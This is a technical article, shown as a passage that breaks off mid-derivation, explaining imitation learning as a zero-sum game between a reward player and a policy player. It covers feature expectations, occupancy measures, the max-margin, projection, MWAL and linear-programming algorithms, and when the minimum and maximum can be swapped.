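# Imitation learning as a minimax game between a reward player and a policy player

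## Imitation, reward and feature expectations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, who may be a person or another program, instead of from a score written by a designer. One family of methods treats the learning as a game between two players with opposed interests. The policy player proposes a way of behaving, and the reward player looks for a way to score behaviour under which the expert still does better than that proposal. Syed and Schapire took this view in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), which addressed a problem that Abbeel and Ng had posed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004).

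Demonstrations are useful because rewards are hard to write. A driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps clear of pedestrians and the curb, and perhaps slightly prefers one lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could put numbers on these trade-offs, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

### The task as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p₀(s) of starting in state s, a probability P(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a numerical reward r(s,a) for each state and action. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a car on a two-lane road, the state could include the car's lane and speed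 and the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the actions could be to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. If the state left out the other cars' speeds, the assumption would fail, because their earlier positions would help to predict their next ones.

A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, whose return is the discounted total r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + …. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Both the environment and the policy involve chance, so a policy's return J_r(π) is the average return over its trajectories.

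In imitation learning the reward r is missing. The learner has trajectories from an expert policy π_E in its place.

### Copying the expert's actions

The most direct use of those trajectories is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's action in each demonstrated state. The learner adjusts π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, usually by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. This requires no simulator and no further driving.

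In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a small network to steer a converted Chevy van from examples of a person driving. This early work exposed a weakness of imitation, because a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to create 14 extra views, as if the van were out of position, and gave each one a corrected steering direction. This worked, but it required knowing exactly how the camera sat relative to the ground, and few tasks have such a convenient way to create the missing data.

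*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how cloning trains a policy on the states the expert visits, although the policy must then act in the states it reaches itself. One mistake can lead to a state unlike any in the demonstrations, where another mistake is more likely. In the worst case, the accumulated error grows with the square of the task's length. How far this happens in practice depends on the data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, ties a cloned policy's success to whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up during execution, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points to recent theory with settings in which the guarantee does not weaken as the task gets longer. Cloning can therefore work well, but its training loss measures agreement with the expert's actions in the expert's states,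 while the quantity of interest is how the learner's return along its own trajectories compares with the expert's.

### Features and weights

To compare returns without knowing the reward, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the designer can list the features that matter and that only their relative weights are unknown. For the car, the features could be φ₁, which is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise; φ₂, which is 1 in the right lane and 0 otherwise; and φ₃, the speed as a fraction of top speed. The reward is then the weighted sum r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃, presumably with w₁ negative.

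The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature along its trajectories:

μ(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ]

The return follows in two lines, since the weights are constants and can come outside the expectation:

J_r(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ,aₜ) ]

= w · E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

Suppose γ = 0.9, so each discounted feature total is at most 10. The expert has μ(π_E) = (0, 10, 6), which means it has no collisions, spends all its time in the right lane, and drives at 60% of top speed. The learner has μ(π) = (0.5, 8, 7). If the true weights are (−0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the expert's return is 3.2 and the learner's is 2.7. Calculating these returns requires the weights, but we can estimate both vectors without them. We get the learner's by running its policy and the expert's by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations.

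Abbeel and Ng matched feature expectations in a driving simulator with a fixed speed and features for the lane and the distance to the nearest car. They estimated each expert vector from a single two-minute drive. For a driver who avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the right-lane entry was 0.598 in the demonstration and 0.604 for the learned policy, and the collision entries were 0.0000 and 0.0001. For a driver who hit as many cars as possible, the collision entries were 0.117 and 0.133, but the middle-lane entries were further apart, at 0.467 and 0.320. The experiment had no true reward, so the only evidence that the learner had picked up each driver's style is these vectors and how the driving looked.

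### Counting visits

Feature expectations summarise something more basic, namely how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a) is the expected discounted number of such visits:

ρ_π(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

Group the terms of the return by state-action pair instead of by time, and it becomes

J_r(π) = Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a), summed over all s and a.

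The return is therefore linear in ρ for any reward, whether or not it is defined by features. Similarly, the feature expectations μ(π) are the sum of ρ_π(s,a)φ(s,a) over all state-action pairs. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) note in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that if there is one indicator feature for every state-action pair, the feature expectations are the occupancy measure.

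Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because a car can only be in a state that it started in or drove into. For every state s the numbers must satisfy

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′), with the last sum over all s′ and a′.

The left side counts the visits to s. On the right, p₀(s) counts the trajectories that begin there, and the last term counts the arrivals from the previous step, discounted once. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel models, describes the equation as conservation of flow with a source. Syed and colleagues prove that these Bellman flow constraints are also sufficient, meaning that any non-negative ρ satisfying them is the occupancy measure of the policy π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′). (In a state that the policy never visits, the ratio is 0/0 and any action can be chosen.) Summing the constraints over all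 states shows that the visits total 1/(1−γ), so multiplying ρ by 1−γ gives a probability distribution. Some papers include this factor in the definition of ρ.

Since the constraints are linear, the valid occupancy measures form a convex polytope, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, so the average of any two is also valid. Averaging two occupancy measures also averages their returns, but averaging the policies' action probabilities generally does not. In a version of the road example where the state is only the car's lane, the car starts on the left, may move right at any step, and then stays there. The reward is 1 for each step on the right, and γ = 0.9. A policy that never moves has return 0, and one that moves at once has return 9. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that moves with probability 1/2 at each step and has a return of about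 8.2. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a return of 4.5, and the ratio formula turns that averaged ρ into a policy that moves with probability 1/11 at each step. A mixed policy, which tosses a fair coin once at the start to choose which of the two original policies to follow, also has return 4.5. This is why so much of the theory works with ρ. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022) makes a similar point about the learner's objective, which is convex in the occupancy measure but not in the policy.

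### From matching to return

Let F be a class of reward functions, and suppose that the learner's return comes within ε of the expert's under every one of them:

J_f(π_E) − J_f(π) ≤ ε for every f in F.

If the true reward r belongs to F, the learner's return under r is at most ε below the expert's. A learner that matches the expert exactly on every function in F has the same return as the expert under every reward in F. Neither result requires identifying r. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) under the true reward the imitation gap, and calls the expected values that the learner has to match moments. Feature expectations are one kind of moment.

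For rewards that are weighted sums of features, infinitely many conditions collapse into one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|w·μ(π_E) − w·μ(π)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖₂,

so for any weight vector of length at most 1 it is enough to bring the two feature vectors within ε of each other. In the car example the expert's vector minus the learner's is (−0.5, 2, −1), whose length is 2.29. The actual gap under the true weights was only 0.5. The larger figure is the price of a bound that holds for all the weights at once.

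The guarantee depends on r being a weighted sum of the chosen features. Abbeel and Ng show that if r departs slightly from such a sum, the harm is at most proportional to the departure. But if the designer has left out something that r depends on, the departure can be arbitrarily large.

The smallest ε that satisfies all the conditions is the largest mismatch over the class. Statisticians call this kind of quantity an integral probability metric. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) defines the metric between two probability distributions P and Q as the supremum of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| over all f in F. The absolute value is redundant if F contains −f whenever it contains f. Here P and Q are the occupancy measures of expert and learner, scaled by 1−γ. The metric is the total variation distance if F consists of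 all functions with values between −1 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance if F consists of all functions whose slope never exceeds 1.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the mismatch has a simple formula that depends on which weights the reward player may use. The first and last rows below come from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), and the middle row comes from Kamoutsi and colleagues.

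| Weights allowed | Largest mismatch | Car example |
|---|---|---|
| Length ‖w‖₂ at most 1 | Euclidean distance between the feature expectations | 2.29 |
| Each weight between −1 and 1 | Sum of the absolute differences | 3.5 |
| Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | Largest shortfall on any single feature | 2 |

The last class is not closed under negation, so its mismatch is not strictly a metric and is negative when the learner beats the expert on every feature. The designer must also choose the sign of each feature beforehand when using this class. The 2 in the table was calculated with a minus sign on collisions.

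### The game

Finding the largest mismatch is the reward player's task, and shrinking it is the policy player's. The payoff is U(π,f) = J_f(π_E) − J_f(π), the expert's return minus the learner's. One player wants it large and the other wants it small, and because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the game is zero-sum. (Ho and Ermon work with costs and Swamy and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which changes the signs and leaves the game as it was.)

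In a simplified version of the game, each player has two choices. The reward player can reward either time in the right lane or speed, but not both. The policy player can choose the earlier learner's policy, with totals of 8 for the lane and 7 for speed, or a faster policy, with totals of 4 and 9. The expert's totals are 10 and 6.

| | Reward for right lane | Reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady policy | 2 | −1 |
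| Fast policy | 6 | −3 |

A best response is the choice that is optimal against a fixed choice of the other player. The policy player's best response to the lane reward is the steady policy, since 2 is less than 6, and its best response to the speed reward is the fast policy. The reward player's best response to either policy is the lane reward. The steady policy and the lane reward are therefore best responses to each other. Such a pair is called a saddle point, or equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing its choice alone. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) explains a Nash equilibrium in the same way. The steady policy trails the expert by at most 2 under either reward. The table doesn't show its half a collision because neither reward depends on collisions.

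Some tables have no such cell. Suppose the car picks a lane at the first step and keeps it, and the expert picks left on half of its drives and right on the other half, for an average total of 5 in each lane. The policy player chooses between always left and always right, and the reward player chooses between rewarding the left lane and rewarding the right. The payoff is −5 when they choose the same lane and 5 when they choose different lanes, so in every cell one player would rather switch, and whoever moves second has the advantage. If the policy player instead picks its lane by a fair coin toss at the start of each drive, its average totals are 5 and 5, which match the expert's, and the payoff is 0 under either reward. If the reward player also tosses a fair coin, neither player can gain by changing its odds, and it no longer matters who moves first.

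## Apprenticeship learning as a two-player game

Matching the expert in the lane example required a coin toss. The first algorithm of this family, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, also chooses between policies at random. It adds one policy to a list each round until some mixture of them has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert, then draws a policy from that mixture.

### The max-margin algorithm

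The algorithm needs k features with values between 0 and 1, some demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning routine that finds the best policy for any reward we give it.

1. Estimate μ(π_E) by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations. Pick any policy π₀ and compute μ(π₀).
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, that gives the expert the largest lead over the best policy on the list. This lead is the margin:

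   t = max over w of min over j of w·(μ(π_E) − μ(π_j))

3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the reward player's move, and step 4 is the policy player's best response. The reward player looks for weights that put the expert ahead of every policy on the list, which keeps the game from cycling. In the lane example, a reward player that considered only the latest policy would alternate forever between rewarding the left lane and rewarding the right. Once "always left" and "always right" are both on the list, no weights put the expert ahead of both, so the margin is zero and the algorithm stops.

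Geometrically, step 2 finds the widest gap between the expert's point and the points of the policies found so far. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem if we label the expert +1 and the policies −1. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) still treats the step this way.

When the algorithm stops, every weight vector of length at most 1 has some policy on the list that comes within ε of the expert. That policy can differ from one weight vector to another, and nobody knows the true weights. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one. Alternatively, a quadratic program can find the probabilities λ_j that bring the mixture Σ λ_j μ(π_j) closest to μ(π_E). The remaining distance is at most ε, so a mixed policy with these probabilities is within ε of the expert under every such weight vector. A mixture of at most k + 1 of the policies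 is always enough.

A current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), likewise presents the method as a way to match features without recovering the reward.

### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that does without the support vector machine. It keeps a single point m, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and sets w = μ(π_E) − m, the arrow from the mixture to the expert. After finding the optimal policy π for that reward, it draws a line from m to μ(π) and moves m to the point on the line nearest the expert:

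m ← m + α(μ(π) − m), where α = (μ(π) − m)·(μ(π_E) − m) / ‖μ(π) − m‖²

For example, let γ = 0.9 and use two features, one for being in the right lane and one for driving at top speed. Suppose the car can follow only three policies or mixtures of them.

| | Right lane | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, left lane | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, right lane | 10 | 0 |
| Fast, often overtaking | 4 | 8 |
| Expert | 6 | 4 |

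The example starts with the slow left-lane policy, so m = (0, 0) and the distance to the expert is 7.21. In the first round, w = (6, 4). The three policies score 0, 60 and 56 under this reward, so the slow right-lane policy has the highest score. The point nearest the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (10, 0) is (6, 0), at a distance of 4.

In the second round w = (0, 4), which rewards only speed, so the fast policy scores highest. On the line from (6, 0) to (4, 8), the step size is α = 32/68, or about 0.47, which moves m to (5.06, 3.76). The distance is now 0.97. The mixture follows the fast policy on 47% of drives, the slow right-lane policy on 32% and the slow left-lane policy on 21%.

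The max-margin version would find the same policies in the same order and then stop, because the expert's point lies inside the triangle formed by the three policies, and mixing them with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50% reproduces it exactly. The projection version can only scale down all its old probabilities by the same factor, so the left-lane policy's share falls slowly from 21% towards the 10% needed for an exact match. A third round reduces the distance only to 0.76.

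Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that the projection algorithm is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1950s technique for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is the squared distance to the expert, and the set contains every achievable vector of feature expectations. They also tried a variant with "away steps", which can take probability directly from a bad policy. With away steps, the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the standard analysis. The speed also depends on a geometric constant of the set, which they did not manage to bound in terms of the task. The variant converged faster in both of their tests, on a 5 by 5 grid and in a driving simulator.

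### Bounds and experiments

The iteration bound comes from how much one round must achieve. While the distance to the expert exceeds ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²). The distance starts no higher than √k/(1−γ), so Abbeel and Ng conclude that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds. For the final policy to be within ε of the expert with probability at least 1−δ, it is enough to have

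m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations (m here is a count, not the point above). This assumes that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1.

The test used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, split into 64 square regions with one feature each. A move failed 30% of the time and sent the learner in a random direction. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, and the expert followed the optimal policy. When the learner knew the expert's feature expectations exactly, the two versions converged at similar rates, with the projection version slightly faster.

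A second test varied the number of demonstrations and compared the method with three ways of copying the expert's actions. One repeated the expert's action in any state that the demonstrations covered and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used the expert's action frequencies in each region, or its most common action there. Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's return after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. However, the comparison favoured apprenticeship learning because its planner knew the transition probabilities, the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features, and its score was the return of the best policy on its list, which a user without the true reward could not have identified.

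The driving experiment covered five styles, including the careful driver and the reckless one from the previous section. In the other three, the driver stayed mainly in one lane or beside it. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the two researchers gave each two-minute demonstration. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. Each cell below gives the expert's value and then the learner's.

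| Style | Collisions | Right lane | Off road, right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

The weights behind the chosen policies mostly made sense, although the theory does not guarantee this. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the driver who avoided cars and 0.234 for the one who hit as many as possible. For the driver who ignored other cars, the weight on collisions was 0.009 and the weight on the middle lane was 0.813. All five learned policies resembled their demonstrations, but a person had chosen each one from a list, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well an automatic mixture would drive.

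### A game matrix with one row per feature

Requiring a learner's return to be within ε of the expert's keeps it from doing much worse than the expert but also from doing much better, which is a drawback when the expert is poor. Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by changing which rewards the reward player may choose. Their features range from −1 to 1, and the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. The designer therefore has to define every feature so that higher values are better, for instance by using the absence of collisions as a feature.

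Weights of this kind can also be read as probabilities, which turns the problem into an ordinary matrix game. The reward player chooses a row, which is a feature, and the policy player chooses a column, which is a deterministic policy. The entry in row i and column j is the expert's lead on that feature, μ_i(π_E) − μ_i(π_j). (Syed and Schapire use the opposite sign.) A weight vector is a random choice of row, and a mixed policy is a random choice of column. For the car example, the matrix is

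| | Slow, left lane | Slow, right lane | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Top speed | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The policy player does best by choosing the slow right-lane policy with probability 3/7 and the fast policy with probability 4/7. Its totals are then 6.57 and 4.57, against the expert's 6 and 4, so the expert's total minus the policy player's is −0.57 on both features. The reward player's best weights are 4/7 on the lane and 3/7 on speed, which give a payoff of −0.57 against either policy.

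In Abbeel and Ng's game, the learner would have had to give up this surplus, because the reward player may choose negative weights, and 6.57 is worse than 6 under a reward that penalises the right lane. When the signs of the weights are fixed, the learner can safely exceed the expert on every feature, because doing so gives it a higher return whatever the true weights are.

The value v of this game, the payoff when both players choose optimally, is never positive. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v is the same whichever player commits first, so we can assume the reward player does. For any weights the reward player fixes, some deterministic policy is optimal and therefore does at least as well as the expert. How far v is below zero depends on how much the expert's policy can be improved.

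A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, proves that the optimal learner must then match the expert exactly on that feature. If the learner had more of the feature than the expert, it would have less of the negated copy, and the reward player could put all the weight on that copy. The payoff would then be positive, which is impossible because v is at most zero. Including the negative of every feature therefore reduces the method to pure imitation.

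Rescaling one feature can also change the optimal policy, as Syed shows. If the speed feature in the example counted 0.5 per step, the optimal totals in the original units would be 6.4 and 4.8, so the learner would drive fast more often. It would still beat the expert on both features, but by different margins than before.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

In practice, the game matrix is far too large to write down, since even 5 actions and 100 states give 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, deterministic policies. Syed and Schapire therefore adapted a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games. In this method, one player adjusts its weights gradually and the other plays best responses. They call their algorithm MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning).

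1. Start with the features, the transition probabilities and an estimate μ̂ of the expert's feature expectations.
2. Choose a number of rounds T and set β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is slightly less than 1 when T is large.
3. Give every feature the weight W_i = 1.
4. In each round, divide the weights by their sum to get w.
5. Find an optimal or nearly optimal policy π for the reward w·φ.
6. Compute or estimate μ(π).
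7. Multiply each W_i by β raised to the power g_i, where g_i = ((1−γ)(μ_i(π) − μ̂_i) + 2) / 4, and begin the next round at line 4.
8. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

The shifting and scaling in line 7 keep g_i between 0 and 1. The further ahead the learner is on a feature, the larger g_i is and the more that feature's weight shrinks. The reward player therefore moves its weight towards the features on which the learner is doing badly.

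In the car example with T = 100, β is 0.895 and both weights start at 1/2. The fast policy wins the first 18 rounds, while the weight on the right lane slowly rises. By round 19 that weight has passed 4/7, and the slow right-lane policy wins for the first time. From then on the two policies take turns, with three slow rounds and four fast ones in each cycle. The fast policy wins 64 rounds in all and the slow one 36, which gives totals of 6.16 and 5.12. The learner is already ahead of the expert on both features, and longer runs come closer to the optimal 6.57 and 4.57.

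Syed and Schapire prove that with probability at least 1−δ the mixed policy ψ satisfies

J(π_E) − J(ψ) ≤ v + ε

if the number of rounds T and the number of demonstrations m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²) and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1−γ))².

Here ε′ is at most a third of what remains of ε after subtracting allowances for imperfect planning, imprecise feature estimates, demonstrations that stop early, and rewards that the features cannot exactly express. The dependence on the number of features is now only logarithmic, because the reward player chooses among k rows and the multiplicative rule is a no-regret algorithm whose average shortfall against the best single row is of order √(ln k / T).

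The figures below are for γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return), with exact planning and the explicit constants from the proofs. For the projection algorithm, half of ε covers the sampling error, as in Abbeel and Ng's argument.

| Sufficient number of | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations, projection | 33,000 | 5.2 million |
| Iterations, MWAL | 9,300 | 28,000 |
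| Demonstrations, projection | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Demonstrations, MWAL | 10,800 | 19,100 |

Increasing the number of features a hundredfold multiplies the iteration bound by about 156 for projection and by 3 for MWAL. If the designer knows none of the signs, MWAL needs 2k + 1 features to cover the same rewards, but this raises its iteration counts to only about 12,300 and 30,800.

The gap in demonstrations probably reflects the proofs more than the algorithms. Syed and Schapire, after corresponding with Abbeel, wrote that they expected their smaller demonstration count to hold for the projection algorithm too. Part of the gap in iterations also comes from the proof or from details of the method. Syed analyses a simpler feature-matching algorithm that gives all its policies equal probability, and his bound for it is 4,000 iterations for k = 10 and 400,000 for k = 1,000. MWAL's advantage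 is therefore clear only when there are many features. All these numbers are worst-case guarantees, and the 2004 driving experiment worked with 15 features, 30 iterations and one demonstration per style.

### Learning from bad drivers

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a similar driving simulator, this time with three speeds. They used one feature each for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving fast. One expert always drove at top speed and ignored collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

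| Expert | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts' behavior, including their faults. MWAL more than halved the fast expert's collisions, but its policy did not slow down to avoid the rest. As Syed explains, the true reward might depend on speed alone, in which case any slower policy would be worse than the expert.

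The last row is a run with no demonstrations. Setting μ̂ to zero makes the algorithm look for the policy with the highest return under the least favourable weights. The learner drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. It behaved the same way after training on the bad expert's demonstrations, so they had contributed nothing. Its information about good driving came from the three features and their signs, which the designers had supplied. The experiment shows that this information can protect a learner from a bad teacher, but a feature with the wrong sign would push the learner just as strongly towards bad driving.

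### One linear program

MWAL solves a full planning problem in every round and returns a probability distribution over policies. Its guarantee applies to the average performance over that distribution, and if the policies differ greatly, the behaviour is hard to describe. Syed and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single linear program over occupancy measures.

Two facts make this possible. The feature expectations are linear in ρ, and the Bellman flow constraints describe exactly which ρ are achievable. Also, when the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the reward player can always do its worst by putting all the weight on one feature. The game then becomes:

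minimise B over B and ρ, subject to

- μ_i(π_E) − Σ ρ(s,a)φ_i(s,a) ≤ B for every feature i
- the Bellman flow constraints, with every ρ(s,a) ≥ 0

B is the expert's largest lead on any feature, and its minimum is the value of the game. In the car example it is −4/7. Dividing each ρ(s,a) by the total for its state gives an ordinary policy, which has the same guarantee as MWAL's mixture but doesn't require choosing a policy at random at the start. We can also turn MWAL's output into an ordinary policy by averaging the occupancy measures of its T policies and then doing the same division.

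Syed and colleagues timed the methods on gridworlds, stopping each once its policy reached 95% of the expert's return. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 regions, the linear program took 11 seconds and MWAL, using the faster of two standard planners, took 1,402. On a 256 by 256 grid with 64 regions, the linear program took 589 seconds and MWAL took 1,470.

The expert was optimal in those tests. The linear program did less well in a driving simulator with experts who were each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. The table gives average returns over 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors. (The averages are too high for weights that sum to one, so the weights presumably were not normalised.)

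| Expert is optimal for | Expert | MWAL | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

MWAL was consistently better than the linear program, although both beat every expert and have the same theoretical guarantee. Nobody can drive faster than an expert who is already at top speed, so the learner's smallest advantage across the features is at best zero, however few cars it hits. The linear program may return any policy that achieves zero. Syed suggests that MWAL did better because it tends to find policies that also do well on the second-worst feature, then the third-worst, and so on. He proves that the multiplicative rule behaves this way under certain conditions, but offers this only as a likely explanation for the driving results.

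The linear program also needs the transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair, so it can't be used for large tasks. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) rewrites it as a saddle-point problem over the occupancy measure, the reward weights and a value function, and approximates the occupancy measure and the value function with a small number of features. The resulting algorithm needs only a simulator, and the number of samples it uses depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The approximation adds an error to the bound, which shrinks only if the chosen features can represent the solution well.

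## When the minimum and maximum can be swapped

The linear program of Syed and colleagues looks for the policy whose worst shortfall against the expert is smallest. In game terms, the policy player commits first and the reward player answers. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, works in the opposite order. It finds a reward under which the expert compares well with every policy, and only then trains a policy on that reward. The two orders lead to two numbers:

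min over π of max over f of U(π,f), and max over f of min over π of U(π,f).

The max-min value is never above the min-max value. For any policy π′ and any reward f′,

min over π of U(π,f′) ≤ U(π′,f′) ≤ max over f of U(π′,f),

and this includes the case where π′ and f′ are the two players' best opening moves. Moving second never hurts, since the second player already knows what it is up against. The difference between the two values is the duality gap. If the gap is zero and each player has a best opening move, those two moves form a saddle point.

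### The theorems and their conditions

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the minimum and maximum can be swapped without changing the game's value when each player can choose at random from a finite list. This was enough for Syed and Schapire's MWAL, where the reward player's list is the features and the policy player's list is the deterministic policies. For a class that does not come from a finite list, such as all weight vectors of length at most 1, the usual tool is Sion's 1958 theorem.

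Suppose the policy player picks x from a convex, compact set (on a finite task, compact means closed and bounded), the reward player picks y from a convex set, and the payoff is continuous, convex in x for every y, and concave in y for every x. Then the minimum and maximum can be swapped without changing the value. Sion's own conditions are slightly weaker. Instead of convexity in x, they require only that, for every y and every level c, the choices of x with a payoff of at most c form a convex set. As x moves along a straight line, the payoff may then fall and rise again, but it may not rise and then fall.

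| Condition | Why it holds in imitation | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies form a convex, compact set | The occupancy measures of all policies form a bounded polytope | Only deterministic policies, or only those that one network can represent |
| Rewards form a convex set | The ball, the box and the non-negative weights that sum to 1 are all convex | Weights of exactly +1 or −1, or the functions of a network of fixed size |
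| Payoff is convex in the policy | It is linear in ρ | The variables are the policy's own parameters |
| Payoff is concave in the reward | It is linear in f | The variables are a reward network's parameters |

Only one side has to be compact, so the reward class may be unbounded. Swapping the minimum and maximum still gives the same value, but a reward that attains the maximum may not exist. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) checks the same conditions for large populations of interacting agents. Its policy side is a compact, convex set of distributions over states and actions, and its objective is concave in the distribution and affine in the multipliers that serve as rewards.

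### One state and two actions

The smallest example has one state, one step and two actions. The single feature is +1 for one action and −1 for the other. The expert picks each action half the time, so its feature expectation is 0. If the learner's feature expectation is m and the reward weight is w, the payoff is −wm. Each cell in the table below gives the min-max value, then the max-min value.

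| | w is +1 or −1 | w is anywhere in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policies | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Mixed policies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If policies are deterministic and w is free to vary, the payoff depends on who goes first. When the learner goes first, the reward player can penalise whichever action it chose and collect 1. When the reward player goes first, its best choice is w = 0, because any non-zero w lets the learner take the rewarded action. The order also matters if policies can be mixed but the weight must be exactly ±1. A learner that goes first can mix evenly and hold the payoff to 0, but a reward player that goes first must favour one of the actions, and the learner takes it. In this game, the two orders give the same payoff only when the set of policies and the set of weights are both convex.

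The minimum and maximum can also be swapped without convexity if the policy class contains the expert's policy and the reward class contains the zero reward. Playing the expert's policy makes the payoff 0 under every reward, and playing the zero reward makes it 0 against every policy, so the min-max and max-min values are both 0. The gaps in the table arise because the deterministic policies exclude the expert's and the weights of ±1 exclude zero. Swamy and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy and that the reward class is convex and closed under negation, which implies that it contains zero. Their game therefore has min-max value 0.

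In practice, the learner has only an estimate of the expert's feature expectations. If a random event with probability 1/2 happened in six of ten demonstrations, no policy may produce exactly those averages. The target is then outside the set of feature expectations that the policy class can achieve, and convexity matters again.

### Why policy parameters are the wrong variables

A second example has two steps, with a choice of action A or B at each. The state at the second step records the first action, but the learner ignores this and plays A with the same probability p at both steps. One feature is 1 if the first action is A, the other is 1 if both actions are A, and each is 0 otherwise, so the learner's moments are (p, p²). The expert plays A at both steps in half of its runs and B at both steps in the other half, so its moments are (1/2, 1/2). The reward player may choose any weight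 vector of length at most 1.

If the policy player goes first, its best payoff is the distance from (1/2, 1/2) to the nearest point on the curve (p, p²). The squared distance is

(p − 1/2)² + (p² − 1/2)² = p⁴ − p + 1/2,

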